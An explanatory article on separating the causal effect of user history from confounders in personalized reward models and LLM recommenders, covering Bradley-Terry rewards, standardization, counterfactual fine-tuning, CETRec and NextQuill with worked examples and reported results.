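# Separating the effect of a user's history from confounders in personalized reward models

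## User history and four causal questions about it

A personalized reward model takes a prompt, a candidate response and information about a user, and estimates how much that user would like the response. Developers use the estimates to steer a language model toward answers that suit the person asking. Most of the information about the user comes from a *user history*, the record of the user's earlier prompts, texts, choices or ratings that the model receives as input.

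Adding the user's history often improves the predictions, and this may be because the history contains information about what the user likes. But the history also depends on what some earlier system showed the user, and it may have shaped the tastes that it now helps to predict. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if something were changed, has terms for distinguishing these possibilities.

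### Rewards from pairwise choices

Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for training language models to give answers that people prefer. People look at a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and pick one. The reward model has to convert a pile of such picks into a score $r(x,y)$ for any response, and it usually does so through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

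$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95% of the time. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded picks as probable as possible by minimizing the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^\ell))$ over all recorded pairs, where $y^w$ is the winner and $y^\ell$ is the loser.

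The formula uses only differences between rewards. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to the rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. When the reward also depends on the user, the added function can differ between users too. If a recipe scores 5 for one person and 3 for another, the first person doesn't necessarily like it more than the second does.

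A single $r$ for all users works poorly when their preferences conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. The shared model learns nearly equal rewards for the two answers, which helps neither user.

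### Where the history goes in

The obvious remedy is to let the reward depend on the user. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write it as $r(x,y,u)$. The aim of personalization is then to find, for every user $u$, the policy (the rule by which a language model produces responses) with the highest expected reward. The letter $u$ hides a practical difficulty, since a system rarely has a usable description of the person. What it does have is a history, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, define as a list of earlier turns, each with the user's query, the response the user preferred and the one the user turned down:

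$$H = \{(q_1, y_1^+, y_1^-), \dots, (q_{t-1}, y_{t-1}^+, y_{t-1}^-)\}$$

The simplest place for this list is the prompt. The developer pastes the earlier comparisons in front of the new one and trains the reward model to make use of them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found this unreliable, for reasons that come up below, and built a method called P-TTT that writes the history into a small part of the model's weights. Each past comparison changes those weights by

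$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\, v\,(k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top$$

where $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ are the model's internal representations of the preferred and the rejected response, $v$ is a direction that stands for high reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. If someone swaps the two labels, the update changes sign, so the direction of the preference cannot get lost on the way in.

A learned user vector is more compact. VRF, the method of Lee and colleagues, follows LoRe and PReF, two methods of 2025, in splitting the reward into shared parts and personal weights:

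$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the functions $\phi_k$, each of which scores one aspect of a response, such as conciseness or formality. Each user has their own weights $w_u$, which add up to 1. LoRe and PReF fit a new user's weights by optimization. VRF instead computes them in a single pass of an encoder over a small set of the user's comparisons, taking into account how uncertain the encoder's estimate is for that user. This uncertainty is usually large because there is little data per user. In PRISM, a common dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, users have 5.7 conversations on average.

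The system can also summarize the history in words. SynthesizeMe, from 2025, infers a persona from past preferences. P-GenRM writes a short persona and a weighted scoring rubric from the history, then grades each response against the rubric. It also mixes in scores derived from the histories of similar users, so one person's reward can change because of what other people chose.

A reward model's accuracy depends on how it is given the user's history. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of answers, where one answer meets the user's personal criteria for a question and the other is designed to avoid them. Pasting the raw history into the prompt lowered the accuracy of general reward models, which had never seen histories in training. Rubrics that a separate model inferred from the same history restored the accuracy and often raised it above its original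 level. The best single score in the main comparison, 75.94%, came from Gemini-3-Flash without any history, so a model can choose correctly for a user about three times in four while knowing nothing about that user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what one user wants and what nearly everyone wants. Human raters also gave the rejected answers somewhat lower marks for general quality (roughly 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0), which may have helped the model choose correctly.

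### The vocabulary, with a recipe

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for recipes. Some users are keen cooks and others cook because they have to; call this trait $C$. Keen cooks ask elaborate questions, which the chatbot answers with detailed recipes. Keen cooks also enjoy detail. Let $A$ be 1 if the chatbot gives a detailed recipe and 0 if it gives a brief one. Let $L$ be the user's verdict, which is 1 if they prefer this recipe to a standard one shown beside it and 0 otherwise.

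A *causal graph* shows such assumptions as arrows from each cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from $C$ to $A$ and from $C$ to $L$. A developer would like to measure the effect of $A$ on $L$, which is shown by a third arrow. But $C$ is a *confounder* because it influences both the recipe and the verdict, so detailed recipes and good verdicts would occur together even if detail affected nobody's verdict.

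In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 users are keen cooks and the rest are reluctant cooks. Keen cooks get a detailed recipe 80% of the time, and reluctant cooks 20% of the time. Keen cooks give a detailed recipe a good verdict with probability 0.9 and a brief one with probability 0.7. For reluctant cooks, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. The log holds 440 detailed recipes with 336 good verdicts (76%) and 560 brief ones with 296 good verdicts (53%). Judging by the log, detail raises the rate of good verdicts by more than 23 percentage points.

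*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) uses the *do-operator* to express what would happen if the chatbot gave everyone a detailed recipe. $P(L=1 \mid A=1)$ is the share of good verdicts among users who happened to get a detailed recipe, while $P(L=1 \mid do(A=1))$ is the share if $A$ were set to 1 for every user. An equivalent notation gives each user two *potential outcomes*, $L(1)$ and $L(0)$, which are the user's verdicts on a detailed and a brief recipe. We can observe only one of these for each user.

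If $C$ is on record, the calculation is short. One takes the success rate within each group and weights it by the size of the group, a method that goes by the name of standardization:

$$P(L=1 \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_c P(L=1 \mid A=a, C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

For detailed recipes this gives $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.60$, and for brief ones $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.58$. The difference shrinks from 23 points to 2, and for reluctant cooks the effect of detail is negative. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives a medical example with twenty heart patients. The crude risk of death is 1.26 times as high with a transplant as without, but 69% of the transplanted patients were in critical condition beforehand, compared with 43% of the rest. After standardizing by condition, the risk ratio is exactly 1.

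The calculation rests on three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among users with the same $C$, which recipe a user got is unrelated to how they would have responded: $L(a) \perp A \mid C$. *Overlap*, also called positivity, means that each kind of user had some chance of getting each kind of recipe: $0 < P(A=a \mid C=c) < 1$. The course notes *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions* add a strict version that keeps this probability a fixed distance from 0 and 1, because estimates become very noisy near those values. *Consistency* means that the verdict in the log is the potential outcome for the recipe the user actually saw.

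Overlap is hard to satisfy with free text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define the treatment as the whole triple of a prompt and two responses, with potential outcome $L(x;y,y')$, and hardly any such triple occurs twice. They therefore require overlap only in the underlying features of the texts, such as tone or length. This works if those features capture everything about a text that affects the reward.

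A causal quantity is *identified* if one can express it in terms of the distribution of the observed data, so that an unlimited amount of such data would determine it. Identification does not establish that the assumptions behind it hold. Pearl stresses that no statistical method can detect confounding from the data alone. Without the column for $C$, the recipe log would still show 76% and 53%, and nothing in it would indicate confounding.

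### Four questions

Real logs seldom record $C$, but they often record a history $H$. Much of the confusion in this area arises because $H$ can occupy quite different places in the graph. Here $h$ and $h'$ denote two possible values of $H$, such as thirty lentil recipes and thirty beef recipes.

The *effect on the model* is the change in a model's output when someone changes the history in its input and leaves everything else alone. Since only differences in reward count, the sensible thing to compare is the lead of one response over another:

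$$\big[\hat r(x,y;h) - \hat r(x,y';h)\big] - \big[\hat r(x,y;h') - \hat r(x,y';h')\big]$$

For example, an experimenter can replace the lentil recipes in the prompt with beef recipes and check whether the score for chili con carne rises relative to the score for lentil stew. Because the experimenter sets the history, no confounder can bias the comparison. Running the model with and without the history also requires no new data from users.

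Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on reward models with the history in the prompt. They reversed the labels in the history, so that the responses the user had rejected were marked as preferred. Only about 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models did use the history, since adding it raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97% for one of the two base models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on easier cues, such as which questions the user had asked before. Some predictions should stay the same after the reversal, because some responses are better for any user. But on that dataset, the model without a history did no better than chance, so general quality can hardly explain why predictions there stayed the same.

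The *effect of the user's traits* concerns the person instead of the model: how what a user writes or prefers depends on who the user is. With $W$ for the text or the choice,

$$P(W=w \mid x, do(C=c)) - P(W=w \mid x, do(C=c'))$$

For instance, how much more likely is a vegetarian than a meat eater to write "no meat" when both need a quick dinner? Nobody can assign a person's tastes, so the do-operator here is a thought experiment, or shorthand for comparing users who are alike in every other respect. The history serves as a *proxy*, a measured variable that stands in for unmeasured traits.

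A user's history is a proxy that also carries other information. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY. In COMMUNITY, the models did much worse on users with at most secondary education when those users were missing from the training data. This group resembled the others in English proficiency and choice of topics, but differed in that nearly all of its members came from a second wave of recruitment. The users' prompts and preferences apparently carried traces of how the researchers recruited them, which the models picked up.

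Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a harder limit in *From Observation to Intervention*. They model a user who tries options repeatedly and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them. Suppose a recipe works half the time, and the user remembers 40% of the failures as successes, so that it seems to work $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ of the time. This user produces exactly the same distribution of choices as a user who remembers accurately and has a recipe that works 70% of the time, however long anyone watches. The trait (a rosy memory) and the environment (a better recipe) therefore cannot be separately identified. The proof covers a fixed bias and an observer who sees only choices. For a bias that grows with the user's own confidence, Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can tell the two users apart by deliberately forcing a run of failures. Whether passive observation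 could ever do so for that kind of bias remains open.

The *effect of the response* is how a given user would judge a response, including one that the user never saw:

$$E\big[L(x;y,y') \mid H=h\big]$$

One causal question is whether a user whose chatbot has only ever offered twenty-minute meals would prefer a slow braise to an omelette. Here we adjust for the history, as we did for $C$ in the recipe sum. If unconfoundedness and overlap hold among users with the same history, the quantity of interest equals $E[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y', H=h]$, which we can estimate from a log. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention past interactions as a possible source for inferring a user's objective, which matters because the objective can affect both the prompt and which response the user prefers.

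The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Including more of a user's past in $H$ makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing. But fewer users then share the same $H$, so it is more likely that none of them ever saw a braise.

The *effect of past exposure* is how a user's present preferences would differ if the user had seen or chosen other things before. With $L_t$ for the verdict today,

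$$E\big[L_t(x;y,y') \mid do(H=h)\big] - E\big[L_t(x;y,y') \mid do(H=h')\big]$$

One causal question is whether a user would now pick fish over chicken if the chatbot had suggested fish all spring. Here the history is the treatment. Users' earlier tastes partly determined that history, so its effect can be identified from a log only if the log also records enough about those tastes. Adjusting for the history is correct when estimating the effect of the response, but here it would remove the effect being studied.

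The notation $do(H=h)$ is easy to misread because it fits both the effect on the model and the effect of past exposure. In a test of the model it means editing a text field, while in a study of exposure it means giving the user a different past. For a lifelong vegetarian, replacing lentils with beef in the prompt may change the scores a lot, even though months of beef suggestions would not change her taste. Exposure can also change a user's preferences when the history has no effect on the reward model's scores.

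### When a good predictor is enough

Someone who only wants to predict can ignore most of this. Pearl grants that ordinary statistics does its job well "so long as experimental conditions remain the same". If the same kinds of users keep asking the same chatbot the same kinds of questions, 76% and 53% are the right figures for next month's log. Confounding even helps prediction, because an elaborate question is a good clue that the user likes detail. Such predictions may be enough for a team that wants to forecast satisfaction or rank answers of the kind its users already see.

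Reward models are usually used to choose new responses, which changes what users see. In the recipe example, users are happy with what they get 63% of the time. If a developer concludes from the log that detailed recipes are better and sends them to everyone, that rate falls to 60%. Giving keen cooks detailed recipes and everyone else brief ones would have raised it to 66%.

Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on data in which two qualities of a response, truthfulness and instruction-following, were correlated to varying degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on examples where the two qualities conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A system that searches for high-scoring responses is quite likely to encounter such conflicts.

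Verhoeven and colleagues found a shortcut of this sort in PRISM, whose responses come from 21 different language models. Their reward models had learned to favor the styles of particular models. Those styles predict people's choices fairly well, but a language model trained against such rewards could score higher by copying them without becoming more useful. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that personalization can make the problem worse, because each user's reward is based on little and possibly narrow feedback, and that a model trained only on a user's past judgments may amplify the extremes among them. This is a plausible argument about risk, not a measurement.

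Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured downstream effects in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, using personalized reward models to guide a language model as it wrote. On a dataset of summaries, a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicted whether the guided system would favor the response the user preferred. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31. When the system wrote titles for researchers' own abstracts, reward models 20 points apart in accuracy led to titles of almost the same quality. Confounding may not be the main cause, since the reward models had learned to score whole responses but the guidance applied them word by word.

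Ma and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy, provided that the test isolates personal preference. Reward models' rankings on their benchmark correlated better with the quality of the responses the models later helped produce than rankings on older benchmarks did. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of sixteen responses and 0.37 when it was used for training, compared with 0.14 or less for the older benchmarks. The comparison included six reward models, so correlations of this size are hard to tell from chance.

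## Counterfactual fine-tuning of a recommender

A recommender system predicts which item a user will choose next. Some recommenders are language models that read the user's history of choices and write the title of the predicted item. Zhang, You and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causality-Enhanced Behavior Sequence Modeling in LLMs for Personalized Recommendation* that such models make too little use of the history. Their remedy, *Counterfactual Fine-Tuning* (CFT), runs the model with and without the history and trains it on the difference. They knew of no earlier work that used causal reasoning for this purpose in language-model recommenders.

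They started by testing BIGRec, a 2023 method that fine-tunes a language model to generate the title of the next item and then looks up the closest real item. They sorted the items in two Amazon datasets into five groups by popularity and counted how many recommendations went to each group. When they removed the user's history from the prompt, each group's share of the recommendations stayed similar.

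This is fairly weak evidence that the model ignores the history. If two models recommend only items from the most popular group, their recommendations have the same spread over popularity groups, even if one gives everyone the same ten items and the other picks ten to suit each user. The label-reversal test by Wang and colleagues is more direct, since it compares predictions for one user at a time.

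### Why the effect needs no confounding assumption

Let $Y_t$ be the next token (a word or piece of a word) in the title, $H$ the history in the prompt, and $I$ the rest of the input, which includes the instruction and the tokens of the title so far. CFT uses the effect on the model, with an empty history as the comparison:

$$P(Y_t \mid do(H=h), I) - P(Y_t \mid do(H=\text{none}), I)$$

Other comparisons are possible, such as another user's history.

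In a log of purchases, the user's tastes are a confounder, so $P(Y \mid do(H=h))$ and $P(Y \mid H=h)$ usually differ. A language model has no access to those tastes except through the text of the prompt. Anyone can type in any history, and the model computes the same probabilities whether the history is real or invented. Nothing outside the input can therefore influence both the history and the prediction, and the do-operator drops out:

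$$= P(Y_t \mid H=h, I) - P(Y_t \mid H=\text{none}, I)$$

Two runs of the model are enough to compute this. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) justifies this formally by treating the prompt as a root variable, one with no causes inside the causal model. Running the language model on a changed prompt then gives the distribution of outputs it would have produced if given that prompt. Other researchers prefer a definition that keeps the counterfactual output close to the one the model actually sampled, but the choice matters little for CFT because it compares probabilities, not sampled outputs.

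The argument applies only to the model. The model was trained on a log of what people reviewed on Amazon, so its weights can reflect any confounding in that log. If Amazon shows beekeeping guides mainly to people who bought gardening books, the model may learn to predict a beekeeping guide from a gardening history. The difference above measures how strongly the model has learned this association, however it arose.

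### The two losses

Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the *normal loss* $L_n$, which for each token is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to the true token when it has the history. CFT adds a *causal loss* $L_c$ with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_n + \lambda L_c, \qquad L_c = \frac{1}{\Omega}\sum_{(u,h,y)}\sum_t \omega_t\, \ell\big(f(x_h, y_{<t}) - f(x_0, y_{<t});\, y_t\big)$$

Here $x_h$ is the prompt with the history, $x_0$ is the same prompt with "None" in its place, $y_{<t}$ is the title so far, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\Omega$ is the sum of the token weights $\omega_t$. The causal loss is low when the difference between the two predictions is much larger for the true next token than for other tokens. Zhang and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.3. After training, the recommender uses only the prediction with the history.

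The notation doesn't specify whether $f$ is a probability or a *logit*, the raw score that a model computes for each token before converting the scores into probabilities. A logit is more plausible. Differences between probabilities can be negative, so they would have to be converted into probabilities again before computing cross-entropy. Because these differences never exceed 1, even a perfect prediction would then give the right token a probability below 0.01% in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

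With logits, the loss has a simple interpretation. A logit equals the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities. If $p_h$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities with and without the history, the causal loss treats the following as its prediction for token $j$:

$$r_j = \frac{p_h(j)/p_0(j)}{\sum_k p_h(k)/p_0(k)}$$

The token weights $\omega_t$ are there because the history matters mostly at the start of a title. After "Harry Potter and the Chamber of", the next word is "Secrets" for any reader. Zhang and colleagues found that an untuned model, given only the preceding tokens, guessed the last tokens of a title correctly 74% of the time, compared with 5% for the first token. Suppose that the model gives "Secrets" a probability of 0.98 and two other words 0.01 each, both with and without the history. The normal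 loss is only 0.02, but all three ratios are 1, so each $r_j$ is one third and the causal loss is 1.10. To limit this problem, the weights decline in a straight line from 1 for the first token to $\beta$ for the last:

$$\omega_t = 1 - (1-\beta)\,\frac{t-1}{|y|-1}$$

For a title of five tokens and $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are 1, 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop sells three books with one-token titles, and a user has reviewed ten gardening books. Without the user's history, the model mostly predicts the bestselling thriller. With the history, it triples the beekeeping guide's probability.

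| | Thriller | Memoir | Beekeeping guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without history | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability with history | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ratio | 0.83 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| Normalized ratio $r$ | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Normal loss if the user chooses it | 0.69 | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Causal loss if the user chooses it | 1.69 | 1.91 | 0.41 |

If the user chooses the beekeeping guide, the normal loss is fairly high because the model still gave the thriller a higher probability, but the causal loss is low because the history raised the guide's probability. If the user chooses the thriller, the normal loss is lower because the model predicted it well, but the causal loss is higher because the model would have predicted it even better without the history. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined loss is 0.86 for the thriller and 1.24 for the guide, so the normal loss still dominates.

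### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested CFT on Amazon reviews from October 2017 to October 2018 in the CDs, Games and Books categories. CDs has about 21,000 users and 14,000 items, and Books has about 68,000 users and 42,000 items. They split the data by time so that the models never trained on reviews later than those in the test set. The language model was Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They added CFT to both BIGRec and D3, a 2024 method that trains similarly but generates titles differently to reduce a bias toward certain items.

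CFT's relative improvement was 9.8% over BIGRec and 9.5% over D3, averaged over the three datasets and four accuracy measures. Absolute accuracy is low because the model has to find one item among many thousands. The next table shows how often the true next item was among the top five recommendations, with each part of CFT added to BIGRec separately and then together.

| | CDs | Games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
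| BIGRec | 11.31% | 5.65% | 3.94% |
| Causal loss only | 12.64% | 5.78% | 3.93% |
| Token weights only | 11.84% | 4.92% | 4.11% |
| Both (CFT) | 13.09% | 6.08% | 4.49% |

The causal loss alone accounts for most of the gain on CDs, a little on Games and none on Books. Zhang and colleagues consider it the more fundamental part of the method, because removing it from CFT usually hurts performance more than removing the token weights. On Books, though, removing the token weights hurts more on three of the four measures. On Games, applying the token weights to the normal loss without the causal loss gives worse results than plain BIGRec. Zhang and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

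With another language model, Llama-3.2-1B, CFT's average gain over BIGRec was 4.2% on CDs and 8.1% on Books. They didn't run this model on Games, where the gain with Qwen had been smallest. On Steam, a dataset about video games, CFT was 40.2% better than BIGRec. But BIGRec did badly there, and CFT's gain over the best traditional recommender was only 3.4%.

*Enhancing Temporal Sensitivity of Large Language Model for Recommendation with Counterfactual Tuning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides further support. It tests CFT as a baseline on the much larger Llama3-8B, where CFT did better than BIGRec on all four measures on each of three datasets. The paper's own method, CETRec, uses the same kind of loss to isolate the effect of the history's order. CETRec adds a code for an item's position in the history to each of the item's tokens, and the counterfactual input gives all items the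 same code. Both inputs contain the same items, so the difference between them reflects only when the user chose each item.

CETRec did better than CFT on all three datasets, but much of the improvement came from the position codes. On the music dataset LastFM, the true next artist was among the top five recommendations 2.6% of the time for BIGRec, 8.1% with position codes, and 8.7% with both position codes and the counterfactual loss.

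### Sensitivity for its own sake

A loss built on the difference that a history makes might teach the model to react more strongly to histories, whether or not the reaction is useful. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of CETRec by reversing the order of the test histories and measuring how much accuracy changed. The version that was more sensitive to order made worse recommendations than the other, and on Steam its recommendations were even worse than BIGRec's.

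The causal loss gives some protection against this because training fits the difference to what users chose next. In the bookshop example, the history raised the probability of the beekeeping guide, which increased the loss when the user chose the thriller. The normalization also helps, because the history has to raise the right item's score by more than it raises the others to reduce the loss.

The protection applies to the history as a whole, but single events in it can still mislead. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Misleads*, give the example of a user who once watched a video about braised pork ribs and now asks for a quick vegetarian dinner. The video raises the score of a three-hour beef stew and lowers the score of the chickpea pasta the user wants.

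To find out how common such problems are, they masked about 48,000 past events one at a time in two fine-tuned recommenders. The event with the most influence on the prediction was only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points more likely than a random event to support the right item, a difference that could be due to chance. They also looked at requests the recommenders had got wrong and found the deletion that most helped the right item in each. In 12% of these cases for one model and 17% for the other, that deletion helped a close competitor even more. A strong reaction to the history is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the user's preferences.

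### A worse prediction without the history

A more serious problem is that training can lower the causal loss without improving any recommendation. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so lowering the true item's no-history score reduces it as much as raising the item's score with the history. Suppose the user in the example chooses the thriller, and training changes only the no-history probabilities, from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to one third each. The causal loss falls from 1.69 to 0.69. If training then reverses the original order, to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the loss falls to 0.21. The user's recommendations are the same in all three cases because the scores with the history haven't changed.

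This also holds for books other than the thriller. Suppose users with this history choose the three books with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The normal loss is lowest on average when the prediction with the history matches those numbers, while the causal loss is lowest when the normalized ratios match them. Both can match only if the no-history prediction is the same for every book. The same reasoning applies to any number of items and histories. A sufficiently flexible model that minimized both losses would therefore give every book the same probability when the history is missing, regardless of popularity. Neither loss contains a term that would prevent this, since the normal loss covers only predictions with a history.

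The results on Books are similar. Without a history, the model trained with CFT recommended many unpopular books, which users are less likely to want, according to Zhang and colleagues. They take this as a sign that CFT makes the model rely less on knowledge unrelated to the user's behavior. That may be right, but a loss that rewards poor predictions without a history would produce the same pattern. Rewarding poor predictions can't fully explain the gains in accuracy, though, because the tests use only predictions made with a history, and those improved.

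The damage matters for new users, who have no history and may get obscure recommendations. It also makes the difference between the two predictions a less reliable measure of what the model gets from the history. After CFT, the difference can be large merely because the no-history prediction has become poor.

Freezing the no-history prediction, an obvious fix, creates a new error. If that prediction stays at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the causal loss is lowest when the model with the history gives the thriller a probability of 0.77, although only half of these users choose it. The thriller's popularity counts twice, once in the users' choices and again in the frozen prediction. A small $\lambda$ would limit the error without removing it.

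Some later methods avoid the problem by using the comparison to decide what to emphasize in training. In *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compute the difference in each token's log-probability with and without information about the user, and use it to weight the token in the normal loss. Each update treats these token weights as fixed, so making the no-history prediction worse doesn't reduce the loss. Their method, PerCE, improved on ordinary training by more than 10% on average on LongLaMP, a set of personalized writing tasks. They compared it with other ways of weighting tokens but not with CFT. *SteerX* (2025) uses the same difference to find the words that reflect a user's preferences.

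Yin and colleagues use a frozen copy of the recommender to find past events whose removal would increase the correct item's lead over a competing item. They then train the model to reach that larger lead with the complete history as input.

For a personalized reward model, the analogous causal loss would be $-\log \sigma(\Delta_h - \Delta_0)$, where $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_0$ are how much higher the preferred response scores than the rejected one with and without the history. Suppose the preferred response is accurate, the rejected one is wrong, and the accurate one scores 2 higher in both cases. The normal loss is 0.13, but the causal loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss, because the history made no difference. Training could reduce the causal loss by making the model stop favoring accurate responses when it has no history. This could make the model worse, since tests by Ma and colleagues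 suggest that much of what reward models get right is general quality.

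## NextQuill and SteerX: which words a user's traits explain

Counterfactual fine-tuning uses the effect of a user's history on a model. *NextQuill* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2025) also tries to estimate how a user's traits affect the way they write. It uses this estimate to decide which words of the user's text a language model should learn from most.

NextQuill trains a language model to write as a particular user would. Most of the data are Amazon reviews. Each example contains a context $x$ (the item's title and description, the user's rating and the title of the user's review), a history $h$ of the user's earlier reviews, and the review $y$ that the user wrote. Some words in a review follow from the item, such as the name of a film's lead actor, which many reviewers would mention, while others follow from the user, such as a catchphrase they put in every review. Ordinary fine-tuning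 gives all these words the same weight.

### One graph for the model, another for the user

The first causal graph describes the model. The history $H$ and the context $X$ affect the predicted text both directly and through a variable that represents their interaction. The effect of the history in this graph is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the history, as in counterfactual fine-tuning.

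The second graph describes the person. The user's traits $U$ take the place of the history, and the outcome $Y$ is the text that the user actually writes. Arrows again run from $U$ and $X$ to $Y$, directly and through an interaction. Zhao and colleagues define the *data-side effect* of the traits on the $t$-th word (strictly, the $t$-th token) as

$$\mathrm{DCE}(Y_t \mid u, x) = P(Y_t \mid do(U=u), x) - P(Y_t \mid do(U=0), x)$$

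Here $U=0$ stands for a reference person without individual traits. The graph contains no confounder that influences both the traits and the text, so the do-operators can be removed and the expression becomes $P(Y_t \mid x, U=u) - P(Y_t \mid x, U=0)$. Researchers know that there is no such confounder for the model because they control its input, but they have to assume this for the person.

Nobody can observe $U$ either, so Zhao and colleagues put the history in its place and let a language model supply the probabilities:

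$$\mathrm{DCE}(y_t \mid u, x) \approx f_D(y_t \mid x, h, y_{<t}) - f_D(y_t \mid x, \varnothing, y_{<t})$$

The function $f_D$ is the probability that a model gives to the word the user wrote, after the model has seen the dataset $D$. By default, the model being trained supplies these probabilities, so the estimates change during training. Both effects then come from the same two runs of that model. The model-side effect covers every possible next word, while the data-side effect covers only the one the user chose.

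If the difference exceeds 0.05, NextQuill treats the word as driven by the user's preferences and gives it a weight $\omega_t$ of 0.7 to 0.9. All other words get a weight of 0.1. Suppose a user likes to begin a last paragraph with "Overall", and the history raises the probability of that word from 0.10 to 0.30. "Overall" then gets the high weight. If the history raises the probability of "film" only from 0.50 to 0.52, "film" gets a weight of 0.1.

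The weights enter both parts of the combined loss $L = L_n + \alpha L_p$:

$$L_n = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,h,y)}\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell\big(f(x,h,y_{<t});\,y_t\big)$$
$$L_p = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,h,y)}\sum_t \omega_t\,\ell\big(f(x,h,y_{<t}) - f(x,\varnothing,y_{<t});\,y_t\big)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.1. $L_n$ is the normal loss with word weights. $L_p$ is the causal loss of counterfactual fine-tuning, except that the weight of a word now depends on its estimated effect instead of its position. Zhao and colleagues describe $L_p$ as aligning the model-side effect with the data-side effect. In the formula, though, the target is simply the word that the user wrote, so the data-side estimate matters only through $\omega_t$.

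### What the weights add

Zhao and colleagues tested NextQuill on Amazon reviews of books, films and CDs and on Reddit posts, using the language model Qwen2.5-3B. They mainly compared it with ContextSFT, which is ordinary fine-tuning with the user's history in the prompt. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a generated text shares with the user's own text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table also includes versions of NextQuill with parts removed, and one that gave the high weights to the same number of randomly chosen words.

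| ROUGE-1 | Books | Films | CDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without history | 0.0752 | 0.0620 | 0.0668 |
| ContextSFT | 0.1661 | 0.1573 | 0.1505 |
| Both losses, equal weights | 0.1827 | 0.1629 | 0.1552 |
| Both losses, weights only in $L_p$ | 0.1876 | 0.1671 | 0.1672 |
| Weighted $L_n$ only | 0.1958 | 0.1865 | 0.1805 |
| Both losses, random words | 0.1811 | 0.1569 | 0.1516 |
| NextQuill | 0.2318 | 0.2015 | 0.1976 |

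On Reddit posts, NextQuill scored 0.1510 and ContextSFT 0.0934. NextQuill also came first on the other measures, except that on Reddit, a method that trains a separate small module for every user had a slightly higher BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words. When a larger language model graded the texts from 0 to 4 for content and style, NextQuill averaged 2.15 on books and ContextSFT 1.79.

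Zhao and colleagues report each part's effect as a gain over fine-tuning without history. The full method gains 208% on books, and well over half of that comes from putting the history in the prompt, as ContextSFT does. Compared with ContextSFT, the causal loss with equal weights adds 0.017 on books and about 0.005 on films and CDs, and the word weights alone add about 0.03 on each dataset. Differences of a few thousandths mean little here, since NextQuill's score on CDs is 0.1976 in the main comparison and 0.1916 in the experiment with random words.

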